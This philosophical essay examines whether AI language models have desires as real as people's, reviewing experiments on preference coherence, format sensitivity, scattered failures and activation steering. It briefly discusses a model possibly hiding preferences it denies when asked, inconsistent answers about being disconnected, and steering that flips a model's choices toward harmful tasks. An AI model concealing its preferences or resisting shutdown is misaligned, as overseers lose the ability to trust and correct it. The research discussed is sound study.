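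On the thread view, every new conversation brings a new agent, so an agent asked "Shall we fly?" and one asked "Would flying be better?" can disagree without either being unstable. An experimenter can still test whether a thread's preferences survive rewording by copying the thread. Suppose a chatbot planning a holiday has said that it prefers trains. The experimenter makes two copies of the conversation and puts one version of the question to each. The copies have the same past, so if they regularly give opposite answers, the thread had no settled preference about flying before anyone asked. On Stalnaker's account, beliefs and desires are dispositions, so what a thread would have done under another wording matters as well as what it did.

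A change of behaviour within a thread need not mean that a model's desires are unstable. Goldstein and Levinstein cite experiments by Mei and colleagues with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and neither gets anything if the other refuses. An earlier version of ChatGPT offered more as proposer after playing the other role. GPT-4's offers stayed the same, but it asked for less as the second player after being the proposer. People may also become more considerate after seeing a situation from the other side, and we wouldn't conclude from this alone that they have no desires about money.

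Goldstein and Levinstein's other reply is that one steady goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the different outputs. A model that praises a policy to one user and condemns it to another would want the same thing throughout, and would be lying to at least one of them. This reply assigns the desire to the whole model, or to its default persona, so it is an alternative to the idea that every session has its own agent.

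Almost any reply can be described as an attempt to please, so the description is informative only if it predicts which changes will affect the model's replies. If the model's goal is to please, its answers should change when the user's wishes do and stay the same under changes no user would care about. Experiments with reordered answers, described below, test this directly.

Steadiness alone is no evidence of a desire either. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) notes that ELIZA, the 1960s chatbot, could be said to have a quasi-desire to know more about the person typing, but suggests that it differs from a language model in more than degree. ELIZA steadily reflected whatever people typed back to them, but it lacked varied ways of pursuing a goal. A thread that keeps to a price limit through ten different offers is better evidence of a desire than a program that makes the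 same move ten times.

### Five hundred outcomes

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues made the largest attempt yet to find out whether models have coherent preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of events, such as "You receive a kayak", "You become a fry cook at McDonald's" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed 23 language models two descriptions at a time and asked which one each model preferred, allowing it to answer only "A" or "B". These choices are close to the evidence that Davidson's interpreter starts from.

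Each pair appeared in both orders, and the researchers combined the answers from many independent samples. They then looked for numbers that would summarise the choices. Each outcome *x* gets an average value μ and a variance σ², which allows its value to fluctuate from one occasion to the next. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. If a kayak has an average value of 1 and a horse has 0, each with a variance of 0.5, the formula predicts that the model picks the kayak 84% of the time. A preference of this kind can be a real pattern even though the model goes the other way about once in six tries.

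The researchers fitted the values to some of the choices and used them to predict the rest. The predictions were more accurate for larger models. They also counted cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. A model choosing by coin flip would produce a cycle for 25% of sets of three outcomes, since two of the eight possible results are cycles. In the largest models, the rate was below 1%.

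That difference is striking, but a low rate of cycles shows only that the broad ranking is steady, and leaves open whether the close calls are. A model that can't decide between a kayak and a horse but always prefers both to an asteroid strike will flip back and forth on the first choice and never produce a cycle. A simple rule can also avoid cycles, such as always picking the option that comes first in the alphabet.

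Other checks by Mazeika and colleagues make such a rule unlikely. They translated the questions into Arabic, Chinese, French, Korean, Russian and Spanish, added typing errors, rephrased the questions, and replaced "A" and "B" with labels such as "Red" and "Blue". For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the values from one version of the questions correlated strongly with those from another, while randomly generated values did not. They also put the questions at the end of long records of unrelated programming work, and the values of seven sampled outcomes hardly changed as they revealed the record in ten stages.

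Other results test whether the values behave like a person's reasons for choosing. A coherent chooser should value a 50% chance of $100 at about the average of its values for $100 and nothing, and larger models came closer to this. The same held when the model had to supply the probabilities itself. The value of "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" was roughly the average of the values for the individual candidates, weighted by their chances. In twenty small scenarios, larger models also valued a situation more if it was likelier to lead to something good, as people value hard work because it may lead to promotion. When the researchers replaced the realistic odds with unrealistic ones, so that hard work made promotion less likely, the values no longer fitted, which shows that their method doesn't produce a fit for just any scenario. A stricter test would be to tell a model that hard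 work now harms its chances of promotion and see whether it stops valuing hard work, as Kenton and colleagues did with the mouse and the cheese.

These preferences raise a problem for the thread view. The researchers sampled the answers independently, so no single thread made more than a few of the choices. If only threads have desires, nothing has the full ranking that emerged from these choices. But the ranking predicts what the next thread will choose, so here the default persona or the whole model seems to be the better unit to ascribe desires to.

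It is less clear that the pattern is a pattern of desires. A chatbot has no use for a kayak, and the models in the experiment never had to do anything to get one. The models' rankings also grew more alike as the models improved, which Mazeika and colleagues think is probably because developers train them on overlapping text. We would expect this if the models were summarising what people generally say they want. Someone who has read a lot of wedding magazines could likewise rank five hundred wedding presents consistently without wanting any of them.

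The closest thing to a test of actions used open questions, such as which painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models chose the option they had valued most highly more than 60% of the time. This is some evidence that the two kinds of answer are connected, but it doesn't show how the models act. A better test would give an agent a budget and a task, and see whether it gives anything up for the outcomes it ranks highly.

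### Changing the questions

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, reached a much less favourable conclusion about whether models have stable preferences. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large on 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They varied whether the possible answers ran from "Very important" to "Not at all important" or the reverse, and whether the model had to give an answer's number or its text. They set the models to always choose the most likely token, so that changes in their answers would come from the format, not chance.

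All five models changed their answers significantly. For comparison, the researchers used the average answers of people in fifteen countries, which had a standard deviation of 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. Neighbouring answers on a four-point question are a third of the scale apart, so an average shift of 0.114 is equivalent to about one answer in three moving one step in the same direction. Changes of format often shifted the models' answers by more than this.

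The comparison with people makes the models look worse than the evidence warrants. It uses differences between countries as its yardstick, and Khan and colleagues didn't ask the same people the questions again with the options reversed. An average over thousands of people also varies much less than one person's answers. The result shows that a researcher can't use one such survey to tell which country a model resembles, but it doesn't show that format sways a model more than it sways a tired survey respondent.

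The effect of reversing the options is evidence against the idea that all the variation comes from a desire to please. A user who wants to know how important a model thinks religion is has no reason to care whether the options run from least to most important or the reverse. A model with a steady goal of pleasing the user should give the same answer in both cases, so part of the instability must have another source. Defenders of the idea could still call this part noise, as Dennett would, but they would have to accept that the noise is considerable.

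In another experiment, the researchers had models rate 100 pairs of job application letters for each of six cultural dimensions, such as individualism against collectivism. GPT-4o had rewritten the letters so that the two in each pair expressed opposite values. Asking for reasons before the rating made a large difference for letters that took a long-term or short-term view (an effect size of 0.77) and almost none for those that differed over hierarchy (0.015). Asking the models to judge as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach had a clear effect on three of the six dimensions. Khan and colleagues say these roles should not change how a letter is judged, but a career coach might well want something different from a letter than a hiring manager does.

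Mazeika and colleagues found strong agreement between versions of their questions, while Khan and colleagues found a lot of change. The two groups asked different questions, but how they measured agreement matters too. A correlation over outcomes that range from a global famine to a free horse depends mostly on the large differences. Suppose the true values have a standard deviation of 1, and each wording shifts every value at random by about 0.3. Two wordings will then correlate at about 0.92. But if two outcomes are only 0.3 apart, any one wording will put them in the wrong order about a quarter of the time. Both findings could therefore hold for the same model, which would, like most people, have firm views about serious outcomes such as famine and weak ones about minor outcomes such as a free horse.

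### Ten lives for one

The two groups disagree directly over one result. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between saving different numbers of people in different countries, and used the answers to calculate how many lives in one country a model would trade for a life in another. They concluded that GPT-4o would give up roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They add that GPT-4o may deny preferring one population to another if asked outright.

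Khan and colleagues suspected that this depended on making the model choose. They tested every pair of eleven countries in both orders, with three trials each. When GPT-4o had to favour one side, it ranked the countries. When it could also answer "No preference", it gave that answer every time.

GPT-4o may value the lives equally and break ties in a regular way when it has to choose. A guest who says that either cup is fine may still take the red one whenever her host insists, and this tells us very little about what she wants. Or the model may have a preference and have learned not to admit it, like a person who claims to treat all applicants alike but keeps hiring people from his old school. We usually decide between these possibilities by making the chosen option worse, since a guest who still picks the red cup when it is half empty isn't just breaking a tie.

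The figure of ten lives for one seems to show that GPT-4o does pay a price, but it depends on a calculation. For each country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve

value of saving *N* lives = *a* × ln *N* + *b*

where *a* says how much the number of lives matters to the model and *b* differs between countries. If two countries have the same *a*, then one life in the favoured country is worth *N* lives in the other when ln *N* equals the gap in *b* divided by *a*. With a gap of 0.46 and *a* = 1, the rate is 1.6 lives for one. With the same gap and *a* = 0.2, it is ten for one. A large exchange rate can therefore come from a strong bias towards a country or from a weak response to numbers, and people too are known to respond weakly to large numbers of victims. It would help to offer the model ten lives against one with "No preference" among the options. If it still chose the one, the case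 for a hidden preference would be much stronger.

### Scattered failures

Pursuing most desires takes more than one answer, and small slips can add up over a long task. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether models that fail do so in the same way each time, as they would if pursuing the wrong goal, or in different ways. They gave the same questions at least thirty times to Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3. The questions included multiple-choice science problems and real software bugs that the models had to fix with tools.

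They split the error into a systematic part and a scattered part,

error = bias² + variance

and called the scattered share of the total "error-incoherence". It's easiest to see how this works with one software test that an agent passes with probability *p*. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the error is 1 − *p*, the squared bias is (1 − *p*)² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). The scattered share is then

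*p*(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*) = *p*

On a single test that the agent sometimes fails, error-incoherence is the pass rate. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten scores 90% because its rare failures are exceptions to what it usually does. The measure is more informative over many tests. For example, if two agents each pass half the time overall, one that passes the same half of the tests every time scores 0%, while one with an even chance on every test scores 50%.

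The scattered share of errors grew in every setting as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions usually take longer, so the researchers also divided the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer attempts were more scattered, although both halves were about equally accurate. Larger versions of Qwen3 failed more consistently than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their failures were at least as scattered as those of smaller versions, though that trend was noisy.

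*Another Short Critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess Paper* suggests that longer attempts may scatter more because of the questions, not the models. On many questions, a short argument can make only one or two of the answers look plausible, while a long one can make a case for any of them. People's answers would then also scatter more when their attempts were longer. This is a good reason to give people the same questions, which the Hot Mess researchers did not do.

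*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects to the study's measure of incoherence. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent although it almost never went wrong, while a rock, or a broken model that always gave the same answer, would count as perfectly coherent. Sohl-Dickstein, who worked on the study, replies that we would be much better off with the first model, and that he trusts measured trends over thought experiments to predict how advanced systems will go wrong. He may be right about that, but the rock example also confirms that a low incoherence score doesn't show that a system wants anything.

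A high score doesn't show that it wants nothing, either. When a darts player's throws land all around the bullseye, we say that she is aiming at it with an unsteady hand. If they land in a tight group to the left, she may be aiming at something else or her technique may be flawed, and moving the board would help us tell which. We should expect failures scattered around a correct repair from an agent that wants to fix the fault but isn't very good at it. Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced systems will probably fail in ways that don't fit any stable goal. Even if they do, their successes can still fit a goal very well.

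One of their experiments separates learning a goal from pursuing it consistently. They trained small networks of various sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance. The larger ones had learned where the lowest point was, and their remaining errors came mostly from inconsistent steps towards it.

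Some of the scatter concerns desires themselves. Hägele and colleagues also asked the models what they would do in situations relevant to safety, removing the answer options so that the models had to reply in their own words. Claude Sonnet 4 answered a question about being disconnected differently in nearly every sample. Because there was no correct answer, they could measure only the spread of the replies, which grew with the length of the reasoning. An interpreter might conclude from one reply that Claude wanted to stay switched on, and from another something else. On this subject, at least, "Claude Sonnet 4 wants to avoid disconnection" predicts little about what the model will say in the next thread.

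Averaging makes the answers steadier. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question, combined up to 32 at a time, and found that the variance was inversely proportional to the number combined. Mazeika and colleagues also averaged many answers before they looked for coherent preferences, so their rankings are probably steadier than any one thread. Similarly, a person's habits over ten years are steadier than her behaviour on any given day.

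### People on the same tests

To judge whether networks are as well interpreted as people, we would want to ask both the same questions, with the same rewording and the same number of repetitions. None of these three studies did this. Mazeika and colleagues compared the political preferences of models with those of politicians, but they had Llama 3.3 70B play the politicians. Hägele and colleagues include a survey in which one group of people ranked the intelligence of AI models, animals, well-known people and organisations, and another ranked their coherence. In every category, the ones that seemed more intelligent also seemed less coherent. This is a finding about reputation, and it may only mean that we know more about the contradictions of famous clever people.

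Khan and colleagues come closest to a fair comparison when they test whether some values predict others. They grouped 65 countries by their inhabitants' scores on six cultural dimensions, and had the five models answer the same survey in the role of people from those countries. For both the human and the model answers, groupings based on only a few dimensions matched the full grouping little better than chance, while groupings based on most of them came close to it. So you can predict little about a population's other values from knowing that it values long-term planning. If this weak connection between values counts against the models, it also counts against people.

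The models did much worse in a related test, in which the researchers asked them to answer as people from fifteen countries would. On average, the models' answers were 6.1 times as far from the real human answers as the human answers from different countries were from one another. A prompt that the researchers had optimised on half of the questions reduced this to 1.9 times. So a persona requested by nationality is a poor guide to what people of that nationality think, though its answers could still be consistent with one another.

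People are sensitive to wording. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the description said that one programme would save 200 people for certain, 72% chose it over a gamble with the same average result. When another group read that 400 people would die under that programme, only 22% chose it. Because the groups were different people, we can't tell exactly how many individuals would have changed their minds, but it must be a large share. Khan and colleagues chose their changes of format partly because earlier research had found that people's judgements also depend on the rating scale, on whether they compare options side by side, and on whether they have to give reasons.

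Economists have also found that people who face the same pair of gambles twice often choose differently the second time. We say that they had no strong preference between those gambles or weren't paying attention, not that they have no desires about money. We expect them to be steadier when the difference between the gambles is large. Mazeika and colleagues' formula likewise predicts that models will often reverse their choices between outcomes of similar value, and rarely between outcomes whose values are far apart.

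People and models are unsteady in one similar way. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and another sum up to five years later. GPT-4o's answers followed a hyperbolic curve, as people's tend to. On this curve, the value of a sum falls in proportion to 1 / (1 + *kt*), where *t* is the delay and *k* measures impatience. With *k* = 0.1 a month, $1,050 in a month is worth about $955 now, so the chooser takes $1,000 today. If both payments are two years further off, the $1,050 is worth $300 now and the $1,000 about $294, so the same chooser prefers to wait the extra month. Such a person will change her mind as the date approaches, even though one formula describes her choices throughout. The comparison is limited, because the researchers left out models whose answers formed no consistent curve, and GPT-4o never had to wait through the delays it was asked about.

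The comparison is weakest over long periods. A woman who wants a promotion may pursue it for years, even after a change of manager, and her colleagues rely on this when they predict what she will do. The evidence on networks covers a single exchange, a game or one long software task, and agents without lasting memory cannot carry a goal further unless someone restates it. The studies also used models from 2024 and 2025, which developers have since replaced with more capable ones that may be steadier.

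| What changes | Trained networks | People |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the same question again) | Failures scatter more as reasoning gets longer; Claude Sonnet 4 answered a question about disconnection differently nearly every time (Hägele and colleagues) | Many switch between gambles the second time; no comparable data on the networks' questions |
| The wording or format | GPT-4o's broad ranking of 500 outcomes stays much the same (Mazeika and colleagues); survey answers often move by more than the typical gap between countries (Khan and colleagues) | The share choosing the certain option fell from 72% to 22% when the description changed from lives saved to deaths; no comparable data on the networks' questions |
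| The context | Rankings hardly change after long programming records (Mazeika and colleagues); a change of role shifts ratings on three of six dimensions (Khan and colleagues) | No comparable data |
| The length of time | Little drift across ten stages of one programming record (Mazeika and colleagues); no data on goals kept for months | Everyday experience of desires that last for years; no comparable data |

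## Whether behaviour is enough or inner structure matters

Even if further research found a network whose behaviour was as steady as any person's, representationalists would still want to know what was happening inside it. They therefore reject premise 1 of the parity argument, that to have a desire is to be well interpreted as having it. They disagree about what inner structure a desire requires, and some of their requirements would cast more doubt on human desires than on a machine's.

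### Fodor's inner sentences

In his *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics* (1988), Dennett notes that philosophers who agreed on little else agreed with Quine that nobody can do without beliefs and desires in daily life, but that one can't make a science out of them in any straightforward way. Fodor was more hopeful. A woman tells her brother on Monday that she will be at Leeds station at three on Friday, and on Friday she is there. No physicist could have predicted it, and Fodor thought that such predictions succeed so often only because they pick out real causes. In his view, the woman's brain contains something like a sentence about visiting her brother, which functions as a desire rather than a belief. The pattern we see in her behaviour is a noisy copy of this cleaner one in her brain, because trains run late and other desires interfere.

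Dennett replied that an orderly pattern need not come from something more orderly. He had already produced bars that nobody drew by having dots take the colour of their neighbours. Birds' wings fit the principles of aerodynamics because birds with worse wings left fewer descendants, and no part of a bird contains a statement of those principles. Similarly, a brain that keeps adjusting itself can settle into sensible habits of thought without containing the rules that describe them.

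Some kinds of order need no inner sentences, but Fodor expected to find them in thought because anyone who can think that Mary loves John can also think that John loves Mary. This is easy to explain if thoughts have parts that can swap places. Trained networks are a good place to test the idea, because many small adjustments produced them and nobody wrote sentences into their weights. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes work by Feng and colleagues on a model that reads about a small imaginary world. The model gives words that belong together, such as "Greg" and "Italy", matching values in one part of its activity, and a decoder can use the match to tell who lives where. Chalmers calls the method suggestive but highly regimented. Dennett may therefore be right that the order arises through many small adjustments, even if the result has some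 of the structure Fodor expected.

Fodor's requirement that desires involve inner sentences is a poor way to exclude machines. Isabella's memory file contains a sentence that states her goal, and Goldstein and Levinstein point out that coding agents often write a bullet-point plan and then follow it. Nobody has found a sentence in a human brain, so on Fodor's requirement the evidence for desires is better in machines, and the claim that humans have desires depends on a discovery that neuroscientists may never make. Chalmers avoids this risk because he thinks beliefs and desires would still be central to explaining people even if their brains were not built around them.

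### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block argued that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing behind it. Two systems could be alike in everything they do and would do, yet only one might be intelligent. His example is a machine that stores conversations.

1. Programmers collect every possible one-hour typed conversation in which the second speaker comes across as an ordinary, sensible person.
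2. When somebody types a line, the machine finds a conversation that begins with that line and prints the next one.
3. When the person answers, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on until the hour is up.

Block imagined a machine that could talk like somebody who wants a promotion and resents a colleague. He thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster, because its programmers had done all the thinking.

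Nobody could build a machine that converses by looking up its replies in a store of every sensible conversation. An hour of typing at forty words a minute comes to 2,400 words, and with only two sensible ways to continue at each word there would be about 10⁷²² conversations. The observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. An interpretationist can therefore say that anything that really talked like this would have to work out its answers. But we can still use the imagined machine to test a definition of desire. Pure interpretationism, on which being interpretable as having a desire is enough to have it, implies that the machine really would want what it talks as if it wants.

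*Behaviorism and psychologism* agrees that Block's machine lacks intelligence but argues that this is because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processing. One such argument might be that the machine can't comment on this morning's news or the rain on the window, so an interpreter like Davidson's, who attends to things that both parties can see, would soon become suspicious. But Block could add conversations for every possible morning, and the original problem would return.

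It seems better to require a system with desires to produce its behaviour and not just look it up. This condition gives up pure interpretationism, but it leaves the parity claim intact if trained networks meet it. A network with 70 billion weights of sixteen bits each holds about a trillion bits, far too few for Block's table. It may still have memorised many answers, as people memorise multiplication tables, so Goldstein and Levinstein look at what networks do with new questions. One network that learned a form of addition began by memorising its training examples, so it got all of them right but did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the examples it had a general method, and it then lost the memorised answers. Another network learned the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Researchers trained it only on games that began with three of the four possible opening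 moves, and it played just as well after the fourth.

Block's machine separates lookup tables from both brains and trained networks. It gives no reason to doubt human desires, since brains are not lookup tables. Someone could accept Block's principle and argue that networks also process information in the wrong way, but they would have to say what the right way is.

### Searle and as-if desires

John Searle argued in 1980 that no program is enough to make a computer understand anything. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rule book. People pass in questions written in Chinese, and the man passes out good answers by matching shapes and following the rules, without understanding a word. Many people reply that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system understands. Searle answered that the man could learn the rules by heart and would still not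 understand Chinese.

Searle distinguished real intentionality, the directedness of thoughts and desires at something, from the as-if kind. A person can be thirsty, but we can only speak of a dry lawn as if it were thirsty. He held that brains have real desires because of their biology, while a trained network has only as-if desires, however humanlike its behaviour. If he is right, a trained network's desires are not as real as a person's.

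*What are large language models doing?* (Frankish, 2024) gives Dennett's reply that we naturally speak of animals, machines and even plants as wanting things, and that any line between systems that really have desires and those we merely find it convenient to describe that way is arbitrary. The reply isn't conclusive, since hills differ from mountains although no exact height divides them. But Searle's view has a problem with humans too. Natural selection acted on what our ancestors did, and as-if desires that produced the same behaviour would have served them equally well. Searle thought that apes and dogs have minds partly because they are made of similar stuff to us. A woman who is sure of her own desires can infer in the same way that her colleagues have desires, but she won't learn which feature of the stuff matters.

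An interpretationist can be almost as sceptical about chatbots as Searle was. Frankish asked ChatGPT about the novelist Balzac, and it said that he had married in the Ukrainian town of Berdychiv. It then said that Balzac was not in Rome on his wedding day, and suggested Berdychiv to a reader who wanted to visit the place where her favourite author had married. Frankish thinks that nobody could have predicted these answers without attributing to the model a belief about the wedding. But he attributes only one desire to it, the desire to play what he calls the chat game, in which the aim is to give replies that count as cooperative by human standards. A chatbot has no needs that informing or comforting people would meet, and he thinks that this single desire predicts its replies as well as a longer list would. He grants that the same description might well fit people's talk taken alone, but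 people have more desires because of everything else they do.

This argument is weaker for agents that edit files and use other software, because they do more than talk. A desire to play the chat game also does not predict which of two tasks a model will choose when either would be a cooperative reply. Models make these choices in regular ways, and researchers have begun to trace what happens inside them as they choose.

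### Changing a preference from the inside

Goldstein and Levinstein think it is easier for representationalists than for interpretationists to find out whether a language model has beliefs and desires, though the answer may be no. We have far less behaviour to go on for language models than for people, but researchers have "perfect internal access" to the models, since they can record every number in a network as it runs. Goldstein and Levinstein add that an inner state must also play the right role in producing behaviour, so inconsistent outputs remain a problem on both views.

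At each layer, a network turns each token into a long list of numbers, its activations. To find out what information these numbers carry, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that takes only the activations as input. Probes on the Othello network classified each square as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. This correlation doesn't show that the network uses the information, so researchers also changed the activations from the pattern for a black tile on a square to the pattern for a white one. The network's moves then fit a board with a white tile there. Adding a chosen direction, or list of numbers, to the activations in this way is called steering.

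Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, did something similar with preferences. They had two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, choose which of two tasks to carry out, and used the method of Mazeika and colleagues to give each task a value. They then trained a probe to predict that value from the activations *x* at the end of the task's description:

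predicted value = *w* · *x* + *b*

They call *w* the preference vector. On tasks not used to train the probe, its predictions correlated with the measured values at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. They then added *w* to the activations at the words of one task and subtracted it from those of the other. When the added vector was 6% of the activations' average size, Gemma chose the task with *w* added 99% of the time. When they swapped the addition and subtraction, it chose that same task 1% of the time. Random directions of the same size had no effect. Adding and subtracting *w* worked about as well when one task was harmful and the other wasn't.

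To check whether the probe was only detecting what a task was about, the researchers compared harmful tasks with harmless ones on the same topics. With Gemma's default assistant persona, the probe scored the harmful tasks 4.5 points lower on average. When they told the model to play an evil character, it scored them 1.2 points higher. A similar probe on a separate program that only encodes text still scored the harmful tasks lower in that case. The preference vector therefore seems to follow what the current persona favours. Although the researchers found the vector with the default persona, steering with it moved the choices of six other personas from about 5% to about 95% on average.

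Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, showed that a hidden positive or negative state can affect a model's later choices. They used steering to attach a positive or negative pattern of activity to one of two otherwise meaningless "zones", then switched the steering off and recorded which zone the model chose. The choices shifted in seven models, and stronger steering shifted them more. The effect remained even when the visible text was identical and only the stored keys and values, which a model carries from one token to the next, were different. It was nearly absent in a model that had only been pretrained on text, and emerged with later training on which of two replies was better. An interpretationist can accept these results, because two threads with the same transcript but different stored states will do different things, and so have different dispositions.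 But someone who read only the transcripts would miss the difference.

Other experiments have found smaller effects. In *Hidden Commitment* (2026), models had to side with one of two documents. Without steering, a Qwen model sided with the second document 51.5% of the time. Steering raised this to 74.7% in one direction and lowered it to 32.2% in the other, while a random direction left it between 51.0% and 52.3%. In a Gemma model, steering changed only 28 of 960 answers, against 2 for a random direction. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) found that steering models along a direction associated with incentives changed their play in simple games "weakly and selectively". *The Value Axis* (2026) reports that training models to prefer certain words raised an inner value signal for those words. Steering along it changed how confident the models said they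 were and how often they backtracked. But raising the signal for an option in the user's message didn't make the models pick it more often, whereas Gilg and colleagues did change Gemma's choices by steering on the words of the prompt.

The strongest result comes from Gilg and colleagues, but the steering that controlled Gemma had no comparable effect on Qwen with the methods they tried. They also found several unrelated directions that tracked preferences, and claim only that such a direction exists, not that it is the only one. Research on persona vectors, which are directions associated with character traits such as sycophancy, faces the same problem. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), which covers 53 traits, cites a proof that steering vectors are not identifiable, meaning roughly that the evidence can't single out one vector as the right one. According to *VSPO* (2026),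 the effects also depend heavily on how researchers construct the vector, which layer they change and how strongly they apply it. Steering may also change only how a model sounds, not what it does. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) therefore measures how strongly a reply expresses a trait separately from what the model does, such as how many dollars it shares with another player.

It is also unclear whether the preference vector represents desire. Gilg and colleagues found that it scores true statements higher than false ones, with the averages almost two standard deviations apart in Gemma. They take this as a sign that the vector generalises. But most people who believe that Paris is in France have no particular desire for it to be there, so the vector may track something broader than desire, such as whether a text is a good thing for the current persona to produce.

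### Believing, accepting and wanting

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that looking inside a system is not enough to settle whether it has a mental state such as a belief. Researchers typically list the features of a belief, find an inner state that has them, and conclude that it is a belief, but other states have those features too.

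The philosopher Michael Bratman distinguished acceptance from belief. A defence lawyer may accept for the length of a trial that her client is innocent, without believing it. In court she draws conclusions from it, keeps her other claims consistent with it and acts on it. To find out whether she believes it, one has to change her situation. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same from one setting to another, while acceptance depends on what is at stake, so she might refuse to bet her own money on his innocence. A probe trained to separate true sentences from false ones would probably respond to the claim whether it was believed or only accepted.

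Friedman and Duede raise a similar worry about desire. They cite a list of its typical features from Timothy Schroeder's work, including acting to bring something about, taking pleasure in it, believing it to be good, and noticing information that bears on it. A steering experiment that changes which task a model picks tests only some of these features. They borrow a comparison from neuroscience, where Krakauer and colleagues doubted that anyone who studied an ostrich feather in isolation would conclude that flight exists.

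Friedman and Duede also discuss an experiment on how Claude, Anthropic's language model, writes rhymes. While Claude was preparing to end a line with "hat", the alternative "cat" still influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. One philosopher took this to show that the inner state was not an intention like ours, because an intention commits us to one option. Friedman and Duede reply that people with a plan often keep a Plan B open and let it shape what they do. We can't tell which description is right by looking at the network alone.

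Friedman and Duede's argument works best against researchers who find a direction first and then name it after a mental state. It applies less to Gilg and colleagues, who began with thousands of choices and checked their probe against changes of persona. Researchers can also record a probe while they change the stakes, and Friedman and Duede agree that work on inner mechanisms can produce important results. They want it to begin from behaviour in varied conversations, with different prompts, tools and amounts of memory. A representationalist can agree to all of this, because needing behaviour to identify a desire doesn't make the desire a pattern in behaviour, just as needing symptoms to identify an infection doesn't make the infection a set of symptoms.

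### Chalmers's thought log

Chalmers proposes a middle course, which he calls propositional interpretability. It uses both a system's inner mechanisms and its behaviour to work out its propositional attitudes, such as believing that something is so or wanting it to be so. Knowing which concepts are active isn't enough, because a network in which "kill" and "humans" are both active could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". And if it represents that a war has started, it could believe this, want it or be reasoning from it as a supposition.

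Chalmers's long-term aim is a thought log, a running record of a system's most important attitudes. A chess program's log might record that it has the goal of winning, that it judges with 80% confidence that a queen move will win, and that it therefore has the goal of making the move. Chalmers draws on two principles that philosophers have used to explain what inner states represent. According to the information principle, a state represents what it reliably correlates with, as certain neurons in the visual system correlate with edges. According to the use principle, a state represents what it leads the system to deal with or bring about. Each has gaps by itself, so many philosophers now combine them. Desire depends mostly on use, and Chalmers thinks that wanting something plausibly consists partly in tending to do what one believes will bring it about.

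When he wrote this, in early 2025, he saw no obvious way to extend probes from beliefs to goals. Researchers can train a probe for belief because they know independently which statements are true, but they had no such information about goals. Gilg and colleagues used the model's own choices instead. Their evidence about the inside of the network therefore depends on behaviour, as Friedman and Duede would expect.

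Chalmers avoids the dispute about machine minds by defining generalised attitudes that don't require a mind, so that even a thermostat can have a goal. Any parity between human and AI desires in this sense would therefore include the thermostat's goal too. He thinks there are several notions of belief and desire, and that which one is real is partly a verbal question.

### Parity without interpretationism

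If representationalism is true, premise 1 is false and the parity argument fails as it stands, though a different argument might still support the parity claim. Its premises would be that a desire is an inner state with the right content and causal role, and that some trained networks have such states, as people do. The second premise needs to be tested by experiment. Gemma has an inner state that changes with what the current persona favours, and researchers can control Gemma's choices by manipulating that state. But no one has shown that this state keeps a system working towards something for weeks, or leads it to try another route when the first one fails.

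There is less evidence about the inner states behind a human's desires than behind a network's. Neuroscientists haven't located a woman's wish for a promotion in her brain, or strengthened it to see whether she then applies for one. Representationalists infer the wish from her behaviour, as her colleagues do, and assume that the right kind of inner state is responsible. They can reasonably be more confident about her desires than about a network's, since her behaviour covers years and includes much more than text. But this difference is only in the amount of evidence, and it could shrink as AI agents work for longer periods.

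If desires require inner representations, whether AI desires could be as real as human ones depends on what those representations must be like. If they only need to play the right causal role, a neural network could come to have them. If they must be inner sentences, an AI agent with a written plan may qualify before we know whether people do. If they require a biological brain, no artificial network will ever qualify. On all three versions, being able to interpret a human and an AI equally well as having desires would no longer guarantee that their desires are equally real.

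## When two interpretations fit equally well

Representationalists can say that what a woman really wants depends on some state of her brain, even if nobody ever finds it. Interpretationists hold that if two interpretations fit everything she does and would do equally well, no further fact makes one of them right. This is indeterminacy rather than ignorance. A detective who can't work out which of two brothers took the money is ignorant, because one of them took it, whereas no hidden fact settles exactly which lost hair made a man bald.

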